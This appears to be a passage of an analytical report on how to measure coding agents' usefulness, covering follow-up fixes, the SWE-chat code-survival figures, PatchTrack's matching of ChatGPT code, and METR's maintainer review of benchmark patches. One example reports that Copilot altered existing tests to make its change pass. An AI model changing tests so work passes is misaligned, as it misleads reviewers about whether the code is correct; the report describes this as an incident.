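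The way people work with agents might explain some of the gap. For 69.6% of the confirmed fixes to agents' merges, the same agent opened both the original pull request and the fix. A developer who works with an agent in quick, small steps may merge a first version and correct it in a second pull request, while another developer would correct the same mistake before merging. Researchers would find a follow-up fix only in the first developer's work.

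Follow-up fixes change the overall success rate much less than the classification of rejections does. Across the agents' full record, which runs a month longer, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues confirmed fixes for 4.5% of merges. If 4.5% of Peralta's merged pull requests also needed fixes, and those counted as failures, the 63% merge rate would drop to a 60% success rate. The true drop would be somewhat larger because the search missed some fixes.

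Other measures don't show agents doing consistently worse than people after the merge. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and counted reverts, in which a project undoes a change completely. Projects reverted Codex's pull requests at about half the human rate and Devin's at about 1.3 times the human rate. Revert rates for the other three agents didn't differ measurably from the human rate.

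Codex has a low revert rate, but in Takerngsaksiri's results 5.5% of its merges needed a confirmed fix, more than for any other agent. These findings are compatible because a project can repair a faulty change instead of removing it. If Codex's faults tend to be small, developers would mostly repair them, resulting in many fixes and few reverts.

Individual commits also provide contrary evidence. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) took over 60 million human bug fixes and checked who had made the previous commit to the same file. For each of the three agents tested, that commit was the agent's less often than its share of the project's commits would predict. This is weaker evidence than a confirmed fix, since the last commit before a fix often didn't cause the bug. But it makes the 1.62 harder to treat as proof that agents' merged code is generally more faulty than people's.

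## SWE-chat: how much agent code survives from session to commit

Before opening a pull request, a developer may spend an hour correcting the agent and discard most of the code it wrote. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) studied this earlier stage by collecting logs of developers' sessions with coding agents and comparing the code the agents wrote with the code the developers committed. It found that 44% of agent-written code reached a commit.

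The first version of the dataset, from April 2026, holds almost 6,000 sessions from more than 200 public repositories. They contain over 63,000 prompts and 355,000 tool calls (single agent actions, such as reading a file or running a command). The sessions come from five agents: Claude Code, OpenCode, Gemini CLI, Cursor and Factory AI's Droid. Claude Code accounts for about 85% of the data. The researchers keep adding sessions. In a later version, with data up to September 2026, 59% of agent code reached a commit.

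### What the logger keeps

The sessions come from volunteers who installed the Entire CLI, an open-source program that records agent sessions. While the agent works, the program saves temporary checkpoints outside the developer's branch. When the developer commits, the program writes a permanent record containing the prompts, the transcript and the file changes, and links it to the commit (Scarlett, 2026, *The Entire CLI*, company blog). Baumann and colleagues searched GitHub for public repositories that contain such records.

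The logger also has to distinguish the developer's edits from the agent's. According to Danjou's *how entire works under the hood*, it checks the files every time the developer enters a prompt, before the agent starts work, and attributes any changes since the agent's last turn to the developer. At commit time, it can then estimate what share of the committed lines came from the agent.

### From tool calls to a survival rate

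The logger's estimate covers only committed lines, so it can't show how much the agent wrote that nobody kept. To calculate that, Baumann and colleagues reconstructed each file's history:

1. They started with the file as it stood in the previous commit.
2. They replayed the agent's writes and edits in order.
3. After each one, they compared the old and new versions line by line and labelled every new line as the agent's.
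4. They compared the result with the committed file and counted the agent's lines that were still there.

This gives two rates:

coding efficiency = agent lines in the commit ÷ all lines the agent wrote

code survival rate = agent lines in the commit ÷ agent lines present when the agent finished

The 44% is the coding efficiency, although the paper's abstract describes it as the share of code that survives. The code survival rate, which leaves out lines that the agent itself replaced, was 50.3%.

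In this invented session, a developer asks for a new function:

| Step | Lines the agent has written so far | Agent lines now in the files |
|---|---|---|
| Agent writes a 60-line function | 60 | 60 |
| Developer objects, and agent replaces 20 of the lines | 80 | 60 |
| Agent writes a 20-line script to test the function | 100 | 80 |
| Developer deletes the script | 100 | 60 |
| Developer cuts 10 lines of the function and rewrites 6 | 100 | 44 |
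| Developer adds 5 new lines and commits | 100 | 44 |

The coding efficiency is 44 out of 100, or 44%. The code survival rate is 44 out of 80, or 55%. The agent wrote 44 of the 55 lines in the commit, or 80%. The developer got the function, so the success rate for this one task is 100%.

### Results from the two versions

| | April 2026 version | Version with data to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
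| Sessions | almost 6,000 | almost 18,000 |
| Coding efficiency | 44.3% | 59.4% |
| Code survival rate | 50.3% | 65.4% |
| Sessions where the agent wrote nearly all committed code | 40.8% | 41.1% |
| Sessions where both contributed | 36.5% | 33.9% |
| Sessions where the agent wrote none of it | 22.7% | 25.0% |
| Turns where the user pushed back or interrupted | 44% | 50.2% |

Baumann and colleagues call a session vibe coding when the agent wrote nearly all (at least 99%) of the committed lines, and collaborative when it wrote a smaller share.

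The 15-point rise in coding efficiency doesn't show that agents improved that much in half a year. The number of repositories more than tripled, to over 700, and three more agents joined the dataset, so the later figure covers different people and different work. Changes in how the researchers processed the logs could also have affected it. Users pushed back more often in the later version even though they kept more of the code, which suggests that the two measures capture different things.

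According to the April version, most of the lost code was deleted by people who chose not to commit it. These deletions account for 42.2% of everything the agents wrote. The agents overwrote another 9.3% themselves, usually after the user asked for a different version, which leaves about 4% that people rewrote by hand. The split between the two smaller categories is approximate, because dividing the coding efficiency by the survival rate implies that the agents replaced closer to 12% of their own code.

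Vibe coding had a coding efficiency of 59.0%, compared with 38.2% for collaborative sessions. The researchers warn that users who vibe code may simply check less. Some of the gap also comes from the definition of vibe coding. A session no longer qualifies if the developer rewrites more than 1% of the committed lines by hand, so the sessions with the most repair work are classed as collaborative.

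### Code that counts as lost

Coding efficiency counts the agent's own rewrites as waste, although rewriting can be a sign of care. If an agent writes a function, runs the tests, finds a mistake and replaces half the lines, its efficiency falls to 67% even if the developer commits every line of the final version. The code survival rate ignores these rewrites, so it is the better of the two measures for judging the final output.

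Neither rate has a separate category for temporary code, such as the short scripts that agents often write to reproduce a bug or inspect data. The method covers all "changed files", so a script that the developer removed before committing would presumably count as rejected work. In the example above, leaving out the 20-line test script would raise the efficiency from 44% to 55% and the survival rate from 55% to 73%. An agent that tests its code thoroughly could therefore score worse than one that does no testing.

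Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that a line-by-line comparison also treats useful code as deleted when a developer rewrites it in a different file or restructures it. Similarly, if a developer renames a variable that appears in 15 lines, all 15 differ from what the agent wrote, although the logic is the same. Matching units of text smaller than whole lines, as PatchTrack does, would recover some of this code.

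People also discard code they write themselves, but there is no human figure comparable to the 44%. The logger records the developer's edits only when the developer enters a prompt or commits, so it misses any line typed and deleted in between.

Discarding agent code also costs little money. The median cost per 100 committed lines was $0.13 for vibe coding and $0.05 for collaborative sessions. The main loss from a discarded line is probably the time someone spent reading it, which SWE-chat notes its measures don't capture.

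### Sessions missing from the calculation

The other errors work in the opposite direction. The logger writes its permanent record only when the developer commits, so a session whose output the developer abandoned completely usually leaves researchers no data. Baumann and colleagues say that most failed sessions are missing for this reason, and that their figures therefore probably overstate efficiency and success.

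How much this matters depends on how much code the missing sessions contained. Let *x* be the number of abandoned lines in unrecorded sessions for every agent line in the recorded ones. The coding efficiency across all sessions would then be

44.3% ÷ (1 + *x*)

The efficiency would be 35% with one abandoned line for every four recorded lines, and 22% with equal numbers of each. The later version's 59.4% would fall to 48% and 30% under the same assumptions. The true value of *x* is unknown, but it may not be small, given that Atlassian's engineers raised no pull request for three quarters of the issues where HULA had produced code.

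The 44.3% also leaves out the 23% of sessions in which the agent wrote none of the committed code. In some of these the agent only answered questions, but in others it may have written code that the developer rejected in full. Counting that code would lower the coding efficiency, but the published breakdown covers only the vibe coding and collaborative sessions.

A third gap comes from matching sessions to commits. One session can lead to several commits, and one commit can include work from several sessions. The first release links 5,851 sessions to 14,459 commits, according to SALT-NLP's *Dataset Card for SWE-chat*. To avoid crediting lines to the wrong session, Baumann and colleagues calculated the efficiency figures only for the 48.6% of sessions with an unambiguous match. Long work spread over many sessions and commits is probably the hardest to match, so the 44.3% figure may mostly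 describe short, self-contained jobs.

### Averages by line, by session and by task

Even a complete record would not turn code survival into a success rate, because the two have different denominators. Suppose a developer gives an agent three tasks and needs two sessions for the last one:

| Session | Task | Lines written | Lines committed | Share committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
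| 2 | B | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 3 | C, first try | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | C, second try | 100 | 80 | 80% |

The agent wrote 1,250 lines and the developer committed 430 of them, so 34% survived. The average across the four sessions is 53%. The average across the three tasks is 57%, because the developer kept 80 of the 200 lines in task C. If all three tasks ended in working code, the success rate per task is 100%.

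Session 3 would probably leave no record in SWE-chat. Without it, the share by line would rise from 34% to 37%, and the average across sessions would rise from 53% to 70%. When abandoned sessions are small, leaving them out therefore distorts the average across sessions much more than the share by line.

The real data show a similar effect. The overall efficiency of 44.3% is much closer to the collaborative sessions' 38.2% than to the vibe coding sessions' 59.0%. If the overall figure pools all lines, vibe coding produced only about 29% of them, although it made up more than half of the sessions in the two groups. Weighting the two groups by their number of sessions would give about 49%. This only roughly approximates a true session average, because it still pools the lines within each group.

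Code can also survive without the task succeeding. If a developer committed all 500 lines that an agent wrote and the project then rejected the pull request, all 500 lines would count as surviving in SWE-chat, even though the pull request would count as a failure in a merge rate. SWE-chat's commits may also be on branches that nobody ever submits, so its data cover part of what happens before a pull request but don't give the submission rate.

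Survival does not measure quality either. Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, which checks for known kinds of security flaw, on each project before and after a commit. Vibe-coded sessions had the higher survival rate, but their commits introduced 0.76 potential vulnerabilities per 1,000 added lines, about five times the 0.14 in collaborative commits. Vibe-coded commits also fixed more, 0.52 per 1,000 lines compared with 0.08, possibly because they involved more security-related code. After subtracting the fixes, they still added about four times as many per line.

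### Sessions with nothing to submit

The most common specific request in SWE-chat was for an explanation of existing code or behaviour, at 19.0% of prompts. Requests to create new code and requests for help with version control each made up 13.4%, and debugging made up 13.0%. Explanations were still the most common specific request in the later version, at 18.2%. About a quarter of the April prompts were classed as "other", which includes short replies that make no sense out of context.

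A submission rate should include only sessions that were meant to produce code. A developer who asks why a function is slow and gets the right answer has nothing to submit, and counting that session as a failure would penalise the agent for answering a question. If 20 of 100 sessions are of this kind, and 60 of the other 80 lead to a pull request, the submission rate is 60% across all sessions and 75% across coding sessions. Separating the two kinds of session requires knowing what the developer wanted.

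The 19.0% is a share of prompts, not sessions, so we can't directly use it to exclude a fifth of the sessions. Many developers presumably ask for an explanation and then a change in the same session. Purely explanatory sessions are also among the least likely to appear in SWE-chat, because a developer who only reads an answer has nothing to commit. They would appear mainly when the developer then wrote the code without the agent.

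That may describe many of the 23% of sessions in which the agent wrote none of the committed code. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rate each session's success from 0 to 100 and told it not to require commits when the user only wanted advice. The sessions with no committed agent code scored only slightly lower on average than the others, which suggests that not all of them were failures.

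Across the whole dataset, 90% of sessions scored at least 50. This threshold is generous, since under the scoring guide, a session can score in the 50s or 60s when a significant part of the work is incomplete or has a known defect. The ratings are also rough, as two people who rated the same 90 sessions had an agreement of only 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Most abandoned sessions, which would presumably have scored badly, are missing from the dataset.

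### Corrections during a session

In Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in a message after 39% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 5%. Pushback covers corrections, rejections and reports that something didn't work. The combined 44% is unrelated to the 44% of code that reached a commit. The two figures matched by coincidence in the April version and now differ.

Some of these objections aren't complaints about the agent's work. SWE-chat also counts changes of mind as corrections, such as "on second thought, skip the tests". Interruptions came most often just after the agent had finished a plan and before it had written the code, so developers who redirected it then lost very little. Most of the interventions Nadi read in Copilot pull requests weren't about mistakes either.

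Other research suggests that people often work out what they want as they go. Tang and colleagues studied 11,579 sessions in Cursor and GitHub Copilot, whereas *SWE-chat*'s figures describe mostly Claude Code. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which analyzes 20,574 sessions, reports Tang and colleagues' finding that developers rarely specify a task fully at the start and refine it over the session.

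A language model labelled the prompts, and it agreed with human annotators about whether a prompt was pushback on 79 of 100 test prompts. If 21% of all the labels are wrong, the true pushback rate could be anywhere from 18% to 60%. It is probably much closer to the measured 39%, because false alarms and missed cases partly cancel out.

A rate per turn also can't be converted into a rate per session. The average session has about ten prompts. If objections fell at random on 44% of turns, 99.7% of ten-turn sessions would contain at least one, and a success rate that counted only sessions without objections would be close to zero. Real objections surely cluster in difficult sessions, so more sessions than that must be free of them. But most long sessions probably include a correction, and many of them still end with code that the developer is happy to commit.

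### Who isn't in the data

SWE-chat covers developers who work on public code, installed a new logging tool called Entire and let others read their prompts. The paper describes them as early adopters. The data excludes companies' private code, where agents may do worse because of old, undocumented systems or better because of well-organised internal libraries. Some public projects are also missing because Entire lets developers keep their session logs in a separate private repository.

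Entire's own repository supplied just under 20% of the April sessions, though its share has been falling. Entire's developers build a tool for tracking agents, so they are unlikely to use agents in a typical way.

The April figures describe agents from January to March 2026, so they are already dated. The later version covers sessions through September, but it pools older and newer ones. A separate survival rate for each month and model would be more useful than a single running average, especially if people give agents harder tasks as the models improve.

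### From the commit to the months after the merge

Tracking the same lines after the commit is difficult. According to Entire's documentation, line-by-line attribution becomes unreliable when developers combine commits, rewrite their history or resolve conflicting changes by hand. Researchers have instead used separate data to study what happens after a merge.

*Will It Survive?* tracked 648,959 lines from merged pull requests in 215 AIDev repositories until the end of 2025, at least five months for every line. By then, later commits had changed or deleted 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the human lines when each pull request counts equally, or 23.4% and 30.1% when each line counts equally. Within the same repositories, the difference was statistically significant when weighted by pull request but not when weighted by line, where a few huge pull requests dominate.

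The choice of weights can matter far more than that. The study gives an invented example with 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines that somebody soon reformats, and the other 99 add ten lines each that nobody changes. In total, 91% of the lines have changed, but only 1% of the pull requests have.

The same team later ran 88 versions of the analysis to test how much such choices affect the comparison between agents and people (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*). Code from agents that developers supervise, mostly Copilot, lasted at least as long as human code in nearly all versions. When the researchers treated every line as independent, Devin's code changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across repositories. When they allowed for lines in the same project tending to change together, that fell to three, which is no more than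 chance would produce. SWE-chat's lines also cluster by session and project, so its 44.3% is less precise than the volume of data suggests.

Other studies disagree about whether agent code lasts. Popescu and colleagues found that human commits were more likely than any agent's to keep all their added lines over periods of up to three weeks, though the differences were small. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed code in 182 repositories. Rahman and colleagues report that it found no significant difference in how soon agents' and humans' lines disappeared, but that later commits removed or changed agents' lines to fix defects at about 1.5 times the rate for humans' lines. When Rahman and colleagues repeated that analysis on their own data, the result for defects depended on how they classified the purpose of each commit.

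These studies start with code that has already been committed, so they leave out the losses SWE-chat measures. Suppose 44.3% of an agent's lines reach a commit, projects merge all of them, and 23.4% of those change over the following months. About 34 of every 100 lines the agent wrote would then remain unchanged, and 56 of the 66 lost lines would have been lost before the commit. With the later version's 59.4%, about 46 lines would remain, and 41 of the 54 lost lines would have been lost before the commit. These totals are only illustrative, because the two datasets cover different projects and periods, and real projects don't merge everything. But most of the loss would still occur before the commit unless projects changed merged agent code far more often than *Will It Survive?* found.

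## PatchTrack: partial reuse of code and ideas taken from ChatGPT

*PatchTrack* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure outcomes between fully accepting and rejecting an AI tool's code, such as keeping part of the code or using only its idea. It compares the code in developers' ChatGPT conversations with the code that projects merged.

PatchTrack's data run from July 2023 to August 2024 and cover a chatbot, so developers had to copy any code into the project by hand. The numbers are historical, like HULA's, but researchers could apply the same method to agents.

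### 338 pull requests with a link to ChatGPT

ChatGPT users can share a conversation through a public link. Ogenrwot and Businge collected pull requests in which someone, sometimes a reviewer rather than the author, had posted such a link. They took 137 from the DevGPT dataset and found another 201 by searching GitHub, for a total of 338 from 255 repositories. Their program, PatchTrack, compared 645 snippets of ChatGPT's code with 3,486 patches, which are sets of changes to files. It sorted the merged pull requests into three classes, and closed ones formed a fourth.

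| Class | Meaning | Pull requests | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch applied | Merged, and contains some of ChatGPT's code | 116 | 97.2% |
| Patch not applied | Merged, but contains none of the code ChatGPT suggested | 63 | 95.4% |
| No patch | Merged, and ChatGPT gave only text | 106 | 100% |
| Closed | Closed without a merge | 53 | None (GitHub records the status) |

Projects merged 285 of the 338 pull requests, but this isn't a useful merge rate because it probably depends on how the researchers found them. The share merged was 72% in the DevGPT part of the sample and 93% in the newer part.

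### How the matching works

PatchTrack classifies a pull request in five steps:

1. It extracts the code snippets from the ChatGPT conversation and downloads the pull request's changes.
2. It removes spaces and comments from both and converts them to lower case, so that differences in layout don't matter.
3. It stores the snippet's tokens in a lookup table. By default a token is a whole line, according to the program's instructions, which are copied on Ecosyste.ms' *PatchTrack* page.
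4. It looks up the added lines in each block of changes. One match is enough to label the block "applied".
5. It labels the whole pull request "applied" if any block is. If ChatGPT suggested code and nothing matches, the label is "not applied".

For the pull requests with applied code, Ogenrwot and Businge also calculated how much of it the developer had kept:

integration rate = ChatGPT's lines found in the pull request ÷ all lines ChatGPT suggested

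In this invented example, a developer asks for a function that reads prices from a file:

| ChatGPT's line | Line in the merged code | Match |
|---|---|---|
| `def load_prices(path):` | `def read_prices(path):` | No |
| `prices = {}` | `table = {}` | No |
| `with open(path) as f:` | `with open(path) as f:` | Yes |
| `for line in f:` | `for line in f:` | Yes |
| `name, price = line.split(",")` | `name, price = line.strip().split(",")` | No |
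| `prices[name] = float(price)` | `table[name] = Decimal(price)` | No |
| `return prices` | `return table` | No |
| `print(load_prices("prices.csv"))` | (deleted) | No |

Two of the eight lines match, so the integration rate is 25%. But the developer kept ChatGPT's whole design. Three more lines differ only because the developer renamed the function and a variable, and without the renaming the rate would be 62.5%. The last line only demonstrates the function, and the developer probably never wanted it in the project.

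The rate also doesn't show how much of the pull request came from ChatGPT, because its denominator is the code ChatGPT wrote. It would be 25% whether the developer added those two lines to a change of seven lines or 700. SWE-chat's coding efficiency has the same kind of denominator.

### What the 25% is a median of

Among the 116 pull requests where ChatGPT's code was applied, the median integration rate, meaning the share of ChatGPT's lines that were kept, was 25%. The rate was zero in the other 63 pull requests where ChatGPT had suggested code. If we include them, the median for all 179 is roughly the 27th lowest of the 116 rates, which can't be above 25% and is probably well below it. The median also doesn't measure the share of all ChatGPT's code that was merged, because each pull request counts equally, however long its snippets were.

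The 25% is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures. When Ogenrwot and Businge split the pull requests by repository popularity, the medians were 22.1% in the less popular half and 16.9% in the more popular half, so the overall median should lie between those numbers, below 25%. They also put the upper quartile at 38%, so only a quarter of pull requests should have kept more than that, but in a set of 89 that they read by hand, 30 kept more than half. The figures may come from different rounds of the analysis. The safer finding is that most developers who used some of ChatGPT's code kept no more than half of it, as in 59 of the 89.

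How often ChatGPT's code "succeeded" depends on how much of it a developer has to keep:

| What counts as success | Share of the 179 merged pull requests with suggested code |
|---|---|
| At least one line kept | 65% |
| At least four lines in a row kept | 21% |
| More than half of the lines kept | about 22% |
| Code used with little or no change | about 2% |

The last two rows assume that the 89 are typical of all 116. Results from earlier research on ChatGPT's code vary just as widely. Ogenrwot and Businge cite a study by Grewal and colleagues in which projects retained 54% of the code with minimal changes, and one by Siddiq and colleagues in which projects merged only 12%.

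### What developers did with the code

Ogenrwot and Businge gave each of the 89 pull requests one main theme. The columns show how much of ChatGPT's code the developer kept.

| Theme | Up to 25% | 25–50% | 50–75% | Over 75% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated refinement | 10 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 26 |
| Structural integration | 8 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 19 |
| Selective extraction | 8 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 18 |
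| Knowledge support | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| Constraint handling | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Direct implementation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

(The paper prints a total of 12 for knowledge support, but the row adds up to 13.)

In repeated refinement, the developer treated ChatGPT's code as a first draft and revised it, often after comments from a reviewer. For example, one developer asked ChatGPT how to represent a calendar service's response. The project merged 15 of the 25 suggested lines, and the main change was a clearer name for one class. Half of the refinement cases kept more than 50% of the code, compared with three of the 37 cases of structural integration or selective extraction.

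Selective extraction means using part of what ChatGPT suggests and discarding the rest. A developer working on Mudlet, a program for playing text-based games, gave ChatGPT the error trace from a crash that occurred when users double-clicked a word. ChatGPT suggested 39 lines to fix it. The developer kept the checks that prevented the crash, and after a reviewer asked for a simpler layout, 18 of the original lines remained. The resulting integration rate of 46% seems a poor summary of this case, since ChatGPT had diagnosed the bug correctly and its fix worked.

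Structural integration means reshaping the code to fit the project's existing design. In Ogenrwot and Businge's example, a developer asked whether Go had a built-in way to strip leading spaces from text. ChatGPT wrote a complete program around a small helper function, and the developer took only the helper, 7 of the 31 lines. The rate is 23%, although the developer got everything they had asked for. This example looks more like selective extraction than structural integration, so the line between those two themes is blurry, and the theme totals are best treated as rough.

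### Ideas without code

PatchTrack found none of ChatGPT's code in 169 of the 285 merged pull requests, either because it didn't match or because ChatGPT hadn't written any. Ogenrwot and Businge read 140 pull requests of this kind and found that many of the developers had used an idea from the conversation. This is idea extraction, and it took several forms:

- An approach. A reviewer on the Dark programming language project asked for a faster way to build a list. The author consulted ChatGPT and then proposed adding each item to the front and reversing the list at the end.
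- A fact needed for a diagnosis. A developer of a cryptocurrency wallet asked where Homebrew, a tool for installing software, puts its files on newer Macs. ChatGPT's explanation helped the developer correct the installation script.
- Wording. A reviewer on faker, a library that generates test data, thought that a comment about Esperanto speakers sounded negative. ChatGPT suggested alternatives, and the author used an edited version.

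Advice on design, concepts or naming was the main theme in 44 of the 84 pull requests where ChatGPT wrote no code. Another 23 concerned documentation, wording or translation.

The 56 pull requests with unused code are more mixed. In nine, the developers rejected ChatGPT's solution for technical reasons or because they preferred another. In 17, the largest group, Ogenrwot and Businge concluded that the developer had adapted ChatGPT's idea to the project. Their main example suggests that this count is too high. A developer had a pattern from ChatGPT for recognising a type of identifier, but switched to the one already in the Laravel framework because a reviewer preferred it. ChatGPT's pattern may have started the discussion, but the project seems to have replaced it rather than adapted it.

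Most of these conversations had some influence, which is also unsurprising, since people usually link to a conversation because they think it matters to the pull request. The examples show that developers use ideas without code, but not how often a typical conversation produces a useful idea. They also don't show what the developers would have done without ChatGPT, and some may have found the same answer in the documentation.

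### Rewritten code and chance matches

Two researchers checked PatchTrack's labels for 230 of the merged pull requests and found seven mistakes. Three were false "not applied" labels: GitHub's interface leaves out file changes longer than 400 lines, so PatchTrack didn't receive the matching code. The other four were false "applied" labels, which can result when a single generic line matches. PatchTrack was right in 139 of 146 cases (95%) after excluding the 84 pull requests without any ChatGPT code, which were trivial to classify.

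This accuracy doesn't settle whether developers really used ChatGPT's code. Ogenrwot and Businge also tested stricter versions of the program that required several matching lines in a row:

| Matching lines required in a row | Pull requests with applied code |
|---|---|
| 1 | 116 |
| 2 | 83 |
| 3 | 47 |
| 4 | 38 |

The researchers report an overall accuracy of about 97% for every version. But the strictest and loosest versions give different results for 78 of the 285 pull requests, more than a quarter, so they can't both be 97% accurate by the same standard. The researchers probably judged each version by its own rule. If so, the scores show only that PatchTrack reliably finds matches of the required length.

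Some of the 78 are probably chance matches on common lines, such as one that returns an empty result. Others must be real reuse by developers who edited every few lines. The price function above has only two matching lines in a row, so it would count as applied under the first two rules but not under the others. If the developer had renamed one more thing in each of those two lines, the integration rate would be zero, even though the design would be the same.

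PatchTrack can also miss reused code that is shorter than a line. In another Dark pull request, a reviewer asked ChatGPT for a simpler way to convert a value, and it suggested `(int)c`. The author adopted a simplified version, but the pull request still counts as "not applied". Ogenrwot and Businge acknowledge that PatchTrack can't recognise code that does the same thing but is written differently.

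A match also doesn't show who wrote the line first. If a developer pastes a draft into ChatGPT and asks for a correction, ChatGPT may return most of the draft unchanged. The developer's own lines would then count as ChatGPT's code, and the integration rate would be too high.

Successive drafts can instead lower the rate, as they do in SWE-chat. ChatGPT produced an average of 3.6 snippets for each merged pull request where it suggested any code. A developer who used the last version of a function unchanged would still have a rate below 100% if the earlier versions were different.

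The larger problem is that the dataset includes only people who opened a pull request and disclosed the conversation. If developers abandoned one conversation for every merged pull request with suggested code, the share of cases in which they kept at least one line would fall from 65% to 32%. Including undisclosed use could raise the share, because people who paste in ChatGPT's code unchanged may be the least eager to mention it.

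### Later pull requests that build on an agent's work

Partial reuse is also common with agents, even though they edit a project's files directly and the developer doesn't need to copy anything. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) observed developers working with an agent on 33 issues. The developers rejected the agent's code changes only 10% of the time and usually preferred to refine them rather than start again. They wrote code by hand on 14 issues, and on 10 of those they only edited what the agent had written.

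Reuse can also continue in a later pull request. GitHub records when one pull request mentions another. *Humans Integrate, Agents Fix* (Khemissi, Chouchen and colleagues, 2026) found that other pull requests or commits had referred to 1,412 (4.2%) of the 33,596 curated pull requests in AIDev. An earlier study of human code review found corresponding rates of 3% for LibreOffice, 5% for Android and 25% for OpenStack.

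People made 1,922 of the 2,010 references, and agents made the other 88. The researchers read all 88 and a sample of 125 by people:

| Purpose of the reference | By people | By agents |
|---|---|---|
| Add to or update the earlier work | 48% | 27% |
| Give context | 9% | 4% |
| Fix the earlier work | 30% | 46% |
| Undo it | 9% | 11% |
| Retire part of it | 2% | 11% |
| Other | 2% | 1% |

People mostly built on the agents' work. One developer added tests and updated the documentation for code from an agent's pull request. In another case, a later pull request reused an agent's version-checking code. Khemissi and colleagues classify this reuse as giving context, so the "add or update" row doesn't include some code reuse.

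Agents mostly corrected earlier work, which was by the same agent in 84 of the 88 cases. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found a similar pattern in the follow-up fixes they studied. When an agent opened the fix, it had usually also written nearly all of the commits.

These references are limited evidence of salvage because Khemissi and colleagues don't separate references to merged pull requests from references to rejected ones. Adding tests to merged code is ordinary development, and the original pull request already counts as a success in the merge rate. Only reuse of a *rejected* pull request would show that the merge rate leaves out useful work. The sample of 125 also contains 25 references for each of the five agents, so it gives Claude Code as much weight as Codex. The 4.2% leaves out cases where someone reused an agent's code without linking to it.

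The label "by people" is also imprecise, because many of those references came from work that people did with an AI tool. Khemissi and colleagues give this share as 56.6% in one place and 43.4% in another.

Studies of rejected pull requests come closer to answering the question, but their categories are too broad. Abujadallah and colleagues found that 18 of 306 rejected fixes by agents had been replaced by another pull request or a better alternative, but this category doesn't show how much of the agent's code the replacement contained. Reuse is clearer in two closed pull requests from Ogenrwot and Businge's own dataset, which added French and Arabic translations that ChatGPT had drafted. The project closed both and merged their contents in a single later pull request. PatchTrack didn't run its matching on closed pull requests, so the 25% doesn't include this reuse.

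### Discarded attempts that still helped

Developers can also learn something from an agent's attempt and then throw away all the code. Microsoft's .NET team described several examples in March 2026, after ten months of using Copilot's cloud agent on the main .NET repository. The team had merged 535 of the agent's pull requests and closed 253 without merging, a merge rate of 67.9%, excluding any still open.

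One of the 253 came from a proposal that .NET should reject certain odd search patterns as invalid. Copilot made the change but had to alter existing tests to make them pass. From those tests, the reviewing engineer learned that .NET accepted the patterns on purpose. The engineer closed both the pull request and the proposal, and estimated that investigating this by hand would have taken several hours. In another case, Copilot tried a new data structure and warned in the pull request's description that the change shouldn't be merged.

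Some of the other closed pull requests were not real attempts. In 56 of the 253, Copilot had changed no lines, typically because the developer had dropped the task or the problem was already solved. Excluding those 56 raises the merge rate to 73%.

Microsoft hasn't counted how many of the remaining 197 closed pull requests were useful. The examples and the estimates of hours saved come from an engineer at Microsoft, which sells Copilot. Some closed attempts clearly took more work than they were worth. One went through more than 20 commits before the team gave up, and the main benefit was learning that Copilot struggled with design decisions.

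Research on AI code review provides a rare estimate of how often developers use an AI's idea but not its code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined a sample of code changes that AI reviewers had suggested and developers hadn't adopted. In 24.0% of cases, the developer had fixed the issue differently, so the AI reviewer had probably identified a real problem in most of them. In another 28.7%, the suggested code was wrong. Counting only adopted suggestions as successes treats both groups as failures.

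Developers sometimes ask for code they expect to discard. One developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) tried three implementations of the same kind of interface in a day, and others described using agents to build prototypes or explore a design.

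## METR's maintainer review: judging patches that no developer screened

In the GitHub, HULA and ChatGPT data, people using an AI tool decided how much of its code reviewers would see. In a March 2026 study by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, researchers made that decision. Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush collected AI-written patches for known issues and showed project maintainers every one that had passed a set of automated tests. The researchers concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of these patches.

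### How the researchers chose the patches

The patches came from SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 issues on which Atlassian also tested HULA. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the issues came from 12 projects that had already resolved them, and developers had screened out any with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. An agent gets the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and succeeds if its changes pass tests it can't see.

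METR used existing runs by five models: the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Four active maintainers reviewed the patches, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 issues, and the models' test scores on those 95 were close to their scores on the full set.

The maintainers read 296 AI-written patches, including all 265 that had passed the tests. METR used the other 31, which had failed, only for a side check. In the main results, METR counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected, so its merge rates cover all the attempts, about 95 per model, except for the roughly 2% of patches with corrupted files.

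The maintainers worked on GitHub, in private copies of their projects, and either accepted each patch or requested changes. METR didn't tell them which patches came from AI. It asked them to apply their usual standards but to overlook missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write good ones. The maintainers also couldn't use the projects' automated checks, which didn't run on such old code. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly, which may have made them more thorough than usual.

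### Correcting for inconsistent reviewers

Two careful maintainers can disagree about the same patch. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 of the human patches that the projects had really merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR then scaled the AI results by that baseline:

corrected rate = share of AI patches accepted ÷ share of human patches accepted

In METR's own example, a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets a corrected rate of 34 ÷ 68, or 50%.

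The averages for the five models follow from two gaps that METR reports. Let *p* be the share of attempts that passed the tests and *r* the share that maintainers accepted. The gap between them is 34.9 percentage points before the correction and 24.2 after it:

*p* − *r* = 34.9 and *p* − *r* ÷ 0.68 = 24.2

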